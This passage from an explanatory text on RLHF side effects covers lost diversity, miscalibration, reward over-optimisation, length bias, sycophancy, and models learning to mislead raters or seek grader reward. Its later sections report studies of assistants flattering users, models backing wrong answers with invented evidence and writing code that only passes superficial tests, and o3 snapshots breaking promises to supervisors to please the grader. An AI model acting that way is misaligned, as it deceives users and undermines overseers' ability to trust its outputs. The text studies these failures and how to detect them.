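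A more basic objection is that a negative tax on today's models may be weak evidence about whether safe AI is easier to build than dangerous AI. One reader pointed out that alignment research could make models more useful on average while a safe version of a very powerful system remained harder to build than an unsafe one. The authors accepted this. Their argument is about commercial incentives, which depend on usability as much as ability because customers pay for what they can get a model to do.

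## Checking for lost variety and calibration

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked a chat model to name a US state. It answered California 95% of the time, Texas 4.8% and Ohio 0.2%. All three answers are correct, so the model would score 100% on an accuracy test, even though it never named the other 47 states. Researchers call this narrowing "mode collapse", after the mode of a distribution, its most probable value.

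An accuracy test can also miss a change in confidence. If training makes a model more confident in every answer, right or wrong, its score stays the same, but users can rely less on its confidence to judge when to trust it.

### How training concentrates probability

The best policy weights each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β), so two answers with equal reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model. In theory, RLHF could therefore remove bad answers and keep all the variety among equally good ones.

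In practice, a reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, and a small β magnifies the difference. Suppose two jokes start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer that joke only 52.5% of the time. With β at 0.05, the best policy produces it exp(0.1/0.05) ≈ 7.4 times as often as the other.

Zhang and colleagues argue that these small differences consistently favour conventional answers, because people like text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias and model it by adding a term to the reward:

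reward(y) = true quality(y) + α log ref(y)

Here α is the strength of the bias, and ref(y) measures how typical an answer is. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives:

opt(y) ∝ ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality(y)/β)

If α is above zero, the exponent is above 1, and answers that were already common gain probability at the expense of rare ones. Three equally good answers would change like this:

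| Answer | Reference probability | Exponent of 2 | Exponent of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 78% | 97% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 3% |
| C | 10% | 2% | 0.01% |

To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness rating from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. People tended to rate the more probable answer as more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's.

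This shows that raters favour typical text, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to do so. Of two equally correct answers, the more probable one may also be clearer. The estimates don't give the exponent for a real training run, because they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The preference may also vary by task. In the 2020 summarisation work, people chose the more probable of two RLHF summaries no more than half the time.

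### Measuring variety within and across prompts

A model can lack variety by giving nearly the same answer each time it gets the same prompt, or by answering different prompts in much the same way. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured both. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and calculated:

within-prompt diversity = average over prompts of D(the 16 answers to that prompt)

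across-prompt diversity = D(one answer to each prompt)

D stands for any score of how varied a set of texts is. They used three:

- **Distinct word sequences:** the share of runs of one to five words that aren't repeats, with a correction for length.
- **Difference in meaning:** 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.
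- **Logical difference:** a score that rises when sentences from different answers contradict each other and falls when one implies another.

### Better on new inputs, but less varied

Kirk and colleagues used the 2020 comparisons to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts, and tested it on both posts and news articles. For instruction-following, they used existing SFT and RLHF versions of the same base model. The hardest instruction-following test used requests with several linked steps, such as listing the contents of a first-aid kit and explaining why each item matters. GPT-4 judged the answers against reference answers.

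RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on familiar and unfamiliar inputs in both tasks. However, the two methods' win rates fell by similar amounts when the inputs changed from posts to news. RLHF held up clearly better only on the multi-step requests. That result fits the idea that RLHF's advantage grows as inputs become less like the training data, but it comes from a single test.

People also judged summaries of 25 news articles. Against the reference summaries, the RLHF model had a 24% win rate and the SFT model 8% when GPT-4 judged, but both had 30% when people judged. The human judgments therefore don't confirm the RLHF model's advantage on news, though the sample is small.

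Later work suggests that supervised training can generalise well with suitable data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that it matched or beat reinforcement learning on two decision-making tasks when the training prompts were varied. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) concludes from a theoretical analysis that supervised training generalises to new problems if its examples cover the methods those problems need.

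Variety fell sharply. Kirk and colleagues give exact figures for a second family of models, OPT, which they also trained on summaries. These are for the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters:

| Measure | Within one prompt: SFT | Within one prompt: RLHF | Across prompts: SFT | Across prompts: RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Difference in meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
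| Logical difference | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

If all 16 summaries of a post were identical, the score for distinct word sequences would be about 1/16, or 0.06. The RLHF model scored 0.07, so it was writing practically the same summary each time it was given the same post. But its summaries of different posts varied as much as the SFT model's.

The Llama model's answers to the same prompt also lost much of their variety in wording and meaning, though not in logic. Its answers to different prompts lost a little variety. Kirk and colleagues regard that small loss as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF pushes a model towards one style whatever the prompt. The OPT results support this at some smaller sizes but not at the largest.

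Raising the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.05 to as much as 1.0 reduced within-prompt variety further and worsened performance. The formula for the best policy implies that a stronger penalty should keep the policy closer to the more varied SFT model, so PPO probably hadn't reached the best policy.

The loss of variety may not matter much for summaries, since a reader usually wants only one. It matters more for best-of-n sampling, where choosing among 16 nearly identical answers gains almost nothing. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety in their initial tests on instruction-following, but they suspect their measures don't work well on longer answers.

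### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tested models on tasks that require unpredictable answers. It compared the Llama 3.1 base model with Meta's Instruct version and with three stages of Tulu 3, an openly published training recipe.

When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the aligned models chose 7 far too often. The base model also chose 7 most often, but its choices were much closer to even. When asked for a sequence of ten such numbers, the aligned models most often gave one with no repeats. A random sequence has no repeats only about once in 650 attempts. It typically has three, as the base model's sequences did.

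The models also played rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that could see the probability of each of their moves. The program played the best reply to the likeliest one, so a predictable model would lose. These are the 70-billion-parameter models' win rates minus their loss rates, in percentage points:

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
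| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

In hide-and-seek, the score fell by 45 points with SFT and another 36 with DPO, so preference training caused only part of the loss. These results matter less in practice because any program can generate random numbers, but a model that bargains for a user could do worse if the other side can predict its next move.

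In the poetry test, West and Potts had people compare four-line poems from the base model, Llama Instruct and the full Tulu model on four topics, judging originality, pleasantness and overall preference separately. The base model's poem was rated the most original on every topic but never the most pleasant, and it was preferred overall on only one. Its winning coffee poem was about adenosine and neurotransmitters, while the aligned models wrote about aromas and mornings.

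Across all the poems, preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. The poems covered only four topics, and a strange poem can seem original without being good. Still, if raters don't reward originality, training a model on their choices does little to preserve it.

### How similar different models are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested many models on 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered every request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

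These are comparisons between finished models, so they don't isolate the effect of RLHF. Similar training data could also make models agree.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a similarity score of 0.8 is less extreme than it looks next to the score of about 0.11 for answers to unrelated requests, because answers to the same request share a topic, vocabulary and format. Even when such answers expressed different ideas, their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of pairs scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times that share, so these shared features do not explain all of the convergence.

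The two teams also disagree about whether the models' metaphors for time cluster around two ideas or one. Jiang and colleagues' plot of the answers shows two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors in answers from 43 of the original models. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in only 3.3%, along with many rarer ideas.

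People have also compared time to a river since ancient times, and neither team measured how often people would choose that metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but suspected that AI had written most of the answers. Without a human comparison, we can't tell from these results whether models' answers are less varied than people's.

### Whether the variety is gone or only hidden

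If a different prompt brings back the missing answers, training made them harder to elicit but did not remove them. Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, is to prompt a model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. They report that this recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

Much of the gain comes simply from asking for a list. Below, the automatic score is 100 times the average difference in meaning, and people rated pairs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). *Verbalized Sampling* gives these averages:

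| Task and measure | One answer at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, automatic | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems, people | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, automatic | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories, people | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, automatic | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes, people | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a plain list without probabilities provides 59–89% of the improvement from verbalized sampling, by the automatic measure. People noticed more benefit from adding probabilities when the model wrote poems and stories, but hardly any when it wrote jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling worked about as well as asking for all the answers in one list, or slightly worse.

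A varied list doesn't prove that the base model's original distribution has survived, because a model writing a list can avoid repeating its earlier answers, as the aligned models did with random numbers. Zhang and colleagues found better evidence when they asked a model for US states with probabilities. The average probabilities over ten trials closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of pretraining text. The model had evidently kept that information, although it almost always answered California when asked for a single state.

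Rewording a prompt has a more limited effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried several wordings, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The most effective wordings reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and this increase could be due to chance.

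Part of the apparent loss of variety may not be a real loss. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett attribute most of it to two changes: aligned models leave out irrelevant and unhelpful material, and they write longer answers that combine points from several of the base model's answers. Ten complete answers to a factual question will resemble one another more than ten partial ones. This explanation works less well for jokes or state names, where one answer can't include all the others.

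*The Price of Format* (2025) found that the fixed template around a chat also narrows a model's answers, even at high temperature, which makes sampling more random. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models were more varied than the human or other data they were meant to match, and that supervised fine-tuning could correct both too little and too much variety.

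The evidence suggests that training hides much of the variety. It is unclear whether training destroys the rest, because a better prompt might recover more. For most users the difference is small, since they ask for one answer and get the typical one. Developers can also try to preserve variety during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several methods, including DivPO, which favours answers that are both good and rare when choosing training examples.

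### Whether users are worse off

A single user may be better off with the typical answer, which is often the one people prefer. The loss of variety becomes a problem when many people use the same models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites two experiments with writers. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that AI help could improve the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more alike. Padmakumar and He (2024) found that essays became less diverse when people wrote them with InstructGPT, but not significantly so with the base GPT-3. Their experiment is therefore more direct evidence about this kind of training.

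Neither result shows that people's own ideas become narrower over time, which is Jiang and colleagues' larger worry. Testing this would require following the same people for much longer, including when they write without AI.

### What calibration means

A language model, like a reward model, is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers can measure confidence by the probability the model assigns to an answer, or ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

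Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Confidence | Questions | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 (70%) | 20 points |
| 60% | 50 | 30 (60%) | 0 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of questions in each group. Here it is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10. If the model gave the same answers but lowered its confidence in the first group to 70%, the error would be zero and its accuracy would still be 65%.

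The best-known example of lost calibration is from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. On part of MMLU, calibration error rose about tenfold, from 0.007 in the base model to 0.074 after RLHF, although the model's average exam score hardly changed.

The same concentration of probability that reduces variety could explain this. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, notes that pretrained models often give well-calibrated probabilities, while RLHF shifts the distribution towards the likelier answers. Suppose a base model gives one option 70% and the other 30%, and is right 70% of the time in such cases. Squaring both probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 84% and 16%. The model still picks the same option and is right 70% of the time, but it is now overconfident by 14 percentage points.

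In this simple case, a temperature of 2 would restore the original probabilities. It wouldn't necessarily correct a confidence figure that the model writes out, because the figure is part of the answer that RLHF trains the model to give.

### Rewarding confident wording

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that RLHF models overstated their confidence on five datasets that included counting, school mathematics and science questions. To find out why, the researchers gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. Every reward model they tested tended to give the high-confidence copy a higher reward, some more strongly than others. A policy can therefore raise its reward by stating higher confidence, without improving its answer.

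Human raters may be one source of this bias. Hosking and colleagues found that people missed more factual errors in assertive texts. A reward model trained on such judgements could learn to give assertive text higher scores even when it is no more accurate.

The same work proposes two fixes. One adds confidence scores to the reward model's training data, so that it learns to favour high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The other adjusts the reward during PPO, raising it for high stated confidence when an answer scores above the recent average and lowering it when the answer scores below. In tests on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, both methods reduced calibration error and kept performance close to ordinary PPO's.

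Neither fix needs people to mark answers as right or wrong, so both take little work to add. But both use human preference or the reward model's score in place of correctness. If raters prefer a persuasive mistake, the training could still teach the model to state it with high confidence.

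## When a higher preference score stops meaning a better answer

Other things besides stated confidence can raise an answer's score without making the answer better. Reinforcement learning trains the language model towards whatever raises the reward model's score, including answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too high. Over-optimisation means continuing to raise that score after people's real preference for the answers has stopped rising.

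Raters make mistakes, and a reward model that accurately predicts their choices will learn those mistakes. If raters like flattery, training on their choices can raise both the reward model's score and the win rate while the answers get worse.

### The point where more training does harm

In the 2020 summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty. Labellers compared the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. Policies that had moved a little way from the supervised model wrote better summaries. When policies had moved further, people preferred their summaries less often than the reward model predicted. Eventually, higher scores went with summaries that people liked less.

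Word overlap was an even worse target. When the researchers picked the best of many summaries by ROUGE, which measures word overlap, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used a reward model.

Tracing this curve precisely would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of people. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the standard for answer quality, called it the "gold" reward model, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a policy against each one. This let them compare the smaller model's score with the gold score at every stage.

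They measured the policy's distance from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score followed a different formula for each method:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The starting policy scores zero on average. The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. For reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve is a − b log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.4 (made-up values, chosen for easy arithmetic). Then log d is 1.5 at the peak, which puts d at 4.48:

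| d | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.18 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

In this example, a developer who stopped at 20 nats would get the best policy, and by 148 nats the policy would be no better than it was at the start.

For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = a/(2b). If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak means choosing among about 1,400 answers.

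The researchers found these formulas by trial and error, not from a theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, according to a small reward model, was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the small model and 0.48 with the gold model. The best of 100, about a tornado full of sharp debris, scored 0.90 with the small model and −0.34 with the gold model. Results for single questions are erratic, though, and the best of 30,000 was a sensible answer about potholes.

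Gao and colleagues also varied the ingredients:

- **Larger reward models** reduced over-optimisation.
- **More comparisons** generally helped, but below about 2,000 a reward model barely beat chance. Going over the same comparisons four times made no difference, while using four times as many did.
- **A larger policy** started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.
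- **A KL penalty** had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

DPO has the same problem, even though it does without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods well, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

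### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose the model's score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. If the policy raises the score by 2 points, quality still rises by 1 point on average, and the other point is error.

Gao and colleagues think the fall in answer quality happens mainly because the policy starts to write answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers are nearly always better in the training data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, and the extra length no longer improves them.

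Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work out how much reward any method could gain. Their result follows from the formula for the best policy, in which an answer's reward equals β log(opt/ref) plus a constant. Here β is again the strength of the KL penalty. Averaging this reward over the best policy's answers gives β × KL(opt, ref) plus the constant. Averaging it over the reference model's answers gives −β × KL(ref, opt) plus the same constant. The difference is the gain:

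largest gain in reward = β × [KL(opt, ref) + KL(ref, opt)]

In the earlier example with three answers and β = 1, the two divergences are 0.297 and 0.267. Their sum, 0.564, matches the rise in average reward from 0.5 to 1.06.

This is a limit on the reward used in training, which may be flawed. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gap between training on a perfect reward and training on a flawed one can grow exponentially with both the size of the errors and 1/β. A small β magnifies errors in the reward as well as real differences.

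In experiments on safety and summarisation, best-of-n came close to the limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. This efficiency doesn't make best-of-n safer, because Gao and colleagues found that it reaches both the gains and the losses at a smaller KL divergence than reinforcement learning does.

The number of comparisons also limits the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive this rough rule:

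attainable true reward ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The rule treats training as picking the best of many random draws, where the expected value of the best draw grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving further from the reference model brings no further real improvement. More comparisons increase the maximum improvement slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √log M by only 40%.

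They tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge and much smaller reward models trained on its choices. The rule fitted the results closely, although plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. They selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training policies, and no people took part, so the rule is more useful for understanding the shape of the curve than for setting K in a real project.

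### Checking one reward model against another

A developer has no gold reward model to show where the peak is. As a substitute, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against one model while scoring them with the other. The second model works like a test set, since the policy has had no chance to exploit it.

The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the higher score. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

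The test catches errors that one reward model has and the other lacks. Bai and colleagues caution that it isn't conclusive, because the two may fail in the same way. Both learned from the same pool of crowdworkers. If those workers favoured long answers, both models would learn to favour them too, and their scores could agree while the policy padded its answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues similarly conclude from theory that combining many reward models removes errors that average out, but not errors the models share.

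Anthropic also had crowdworkers compare policy snapshots from different points in training. The policies improved a lot, but the workers' choices didn't match the reward model's predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the mismatch to the policies' answers drifting away from the reward model's training data.

### How much of the gain is length

Bias toward length is the best-studied shared error. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model judged people's edits to summaries almost as well as people did, except when an edit both improved a summary and shortened it. The reward model scored those edited versions above the originals only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred them 76.4% of the time.

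In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much PPO's gains in reward depend on answer length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three kinds of comparison: human choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack Exchange), and artificially generated pairs of chat replies (RLCD). To separate length from other improvements, they grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and measured how much the reward rose within each group.

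They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only getting close to a target length. Language models acting as annotators compared the resulting policies with the SFT model:

| Data | Average length, SFT to PPO (tokens) | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, normal PPO | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 to 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
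| RLCD | 59 to 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, one of the three datasets tested, almost all of the increase in reward came from longer answers. On all three, a reward based only on length did about as well as one learned from comparisons between answers.

The judges' liking for long answers doesn't explain all the results. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Removing the KL penalty made the policy's answers longer but lowered its win rate to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty prevents repetitive padding, so the policy lengthens its answers with more descriptive text instead.

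The reward models in this study were also weak. The one for WebGPT predicted only 61.5% of choices, and balancing its training data by length reduced accuracy to 52.6%, so it had apparently learned little besides length. Better reward models can learn more than that. In the 2024 reproduction of the summarisation work, the largest PPO model beat the supervised one at every summary length.

Length inflation still occurs in newer models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled the average answer length of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version of GRPO that adjusts the reward for length kept the average at 1,178 tokens while raising the model's Arena-Hard score from 77.2 to 92.8.

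Removing length from the reward can cause errors, because people sometimes want a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two such corrections made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. The paper's main warning is that correcting one bias can push the policy towards exploiting another.

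### Win rates that allow for length

AI judges share the preference for length, which affects many published win rates. On AlpacaEval, for example, the judge compares a model's answers to 805 requests with a baseline model's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected it with a regression similar to the one for the Reddit summaries:

log-odds of winning = model effect + c × tanh(length difference / s) + request effect

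Here s is the typical spread of length differences, and c measures how much length influences the judge for that model. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The request effect accounts for the fact that some requests are harder for the baseline. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length difference to zero and recalculated the win rate.

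They tested it by telling GPT-4 Turbo to be brief or detailed, then comparing the results with its own normal answers:

| Instruction | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be as concise as possible | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

The correction removed most of the gain in score from asking a model for detail. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models that improvement could be chance (p = 0.07). The open models trained with RLHF fell furthest in the ranking, which suggests that some of their earlier success came from the length of their answers.

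Controlling for length makes a win rate harder to manipulate, but not impossible. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved the controlled win rate of a trained Llama 3 model between 23% and 29% just by changing the requested answer length. Like the adjustment for the Reddit summaries, the correction can also remove credit for useful detail.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with their mistakes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in four ways:

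- **Feedback:** the assistants praised the same argument, poem or solution more if the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and less if the user disliked it.
- **Doubt:** when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants sometimes gave up correct answers. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- **Suggestion:** when the user tentatively proposed a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.
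- **Repeated errors:** when the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often went along with it, although they could name the right poet when asked.

All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, so the researchers looked for the cause in data Anthropic had published, in which people chose between two answers. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 of these pairs on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive each answer was, and the researchers used the features to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

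Optimising answers against the reward model for Claude 2 increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. Sharma and colleagues tested whether that reward model gave lower scores to more truthful answers. They scored answers again with the same model, after adding a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. Best-of-n sampling, which selects the highest-scoring of several answers, then picked more truthful answers than it had with the original scores.

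The problem appeared in a released product when OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The model started to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes this to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which combined with other changes to weaken the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release checks and released the update anyway.

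Later work has questioned how far ordinary comparisons are to blame. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is often correct. Their automated grader first judges whether the user's claim is valid, then how far the answer supports it. They applied it to three sets of human comparisons:

| Data | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) | Gap for invalid moral or personal claims |
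|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them. The last column shows that the results depend heavily on who is choosing and what their task is. Chatbot Arena's voters rewarded agreement with invalid claims about morals and relationships, while Community Alignment's raters, recruited in five countries for a study of differing values, slightly penalised it.

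A weak preference for agreeable answers in the data could still make a model strongly sycophantic after training. In Anthropic's comparisons, when two answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time. A reward model that learned only this would score agreeable answers about 0.35 higher. With β at 0.05, the best policy would then multiply their odds by about 1,200. Real training stops well short of that policy, and real reward models also learn to give accurate answers higher scores, so the actual effect should be smaller.

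Inappropriate agreement also has sources other than human raters. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before a request raised it by 6.97 points. In another experiment, a language model judged answers by criteria that either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. Training a small Llama model on the criteria that emphasised these values produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than training on the criteria that played them down.

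### Wrong answers that raters accept

A policy can also earn approval by making its mistakes harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using programming problems and questions about long passages. The tasks had known correct answers, and people had only a few minutes to judge each response.

After RLHF, people approved of more answers, but the models weren't correct more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. The models had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried. They learned this from ordinary training for approval, although the researchers hadn't trained them to deceive anyone.

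The time limit matters because people with more time would catch more errors. But raters in commercial projects also have limited time, and often have no correct answer to check against. Asking more raters of the same kind wouldn't solve this, since they would tend to miss the same mistakes.

### Models that side with their grader

The policy could have learned each of the shortcuts described so far without representing the scoring process. A more capable model might work out what its grader rewards and aim for that directly, which researchers call reward-seeking. A high win rate can't rule this out, because a model that is trying to help could have the same win rate.

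Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They trained copies of a model on two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. If the copies' behavior then differs in the direction of what each was taught the grader rewards, the model is giving more weight to the grader than to the leadership.

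They used snapshots from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, from a run that trained capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish a coding task:

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
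| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The later snapshots also followed the grader's preferences more across 14 coding tests about style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Their responses to conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. In a separate comparison, training a different OpenAI model to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

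The documents may have had side effects. Both versions made the earlier snapshot break its promise much less often than before, perhaps because both discussed honesty. The snapshots also aren't the o3 that OpenAI released, and their training aimed at capability, not at winning human comparisons, so the results don't show that RLHF itself causes reward-seeking. But a model that has learned to look for what its grader rewards could do the same when the grader is human feedback. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their formulas might fail once models could deliberately manipulate the reward.

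### Which check finds which failure

The checks differ in what they can detect:

| Check | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New human comparisons at several points in training, by raters who supplied no training data | A score that rises while real preference falls | Faults that raters like or don't notice |
| A second reward model trained on separate comparisons | Exploitation of one reward model's own errors | Errors that both models learned from similar raters |
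| Length-controlled win rates | Gains that come only from longer answers | Flattery and other shortcuts |
| Experts with enough time, or questions with known answers | Persuasive mistakes | Problems on tasks where nobody can establish the right answer |
| The same question with different opinions from the user | Sycophancy | Errors unrelated to the user's views |
| Opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards | Reward-seeking | Shortcuts the model takes without considering the grader |

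Cost affects how often a developer can use each check. A second reward model can score every snapshot automatically, so it works well as an early warning. When the two scores diverge, it makes sense to pay for new human comparisons. Expert checking is slower and more expensive, but it matters most for answers that ordinary raters approve of.

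## Finding the cause of a loss and reducing it

A model can score lower on a benchmark after RLHF for three reasons:

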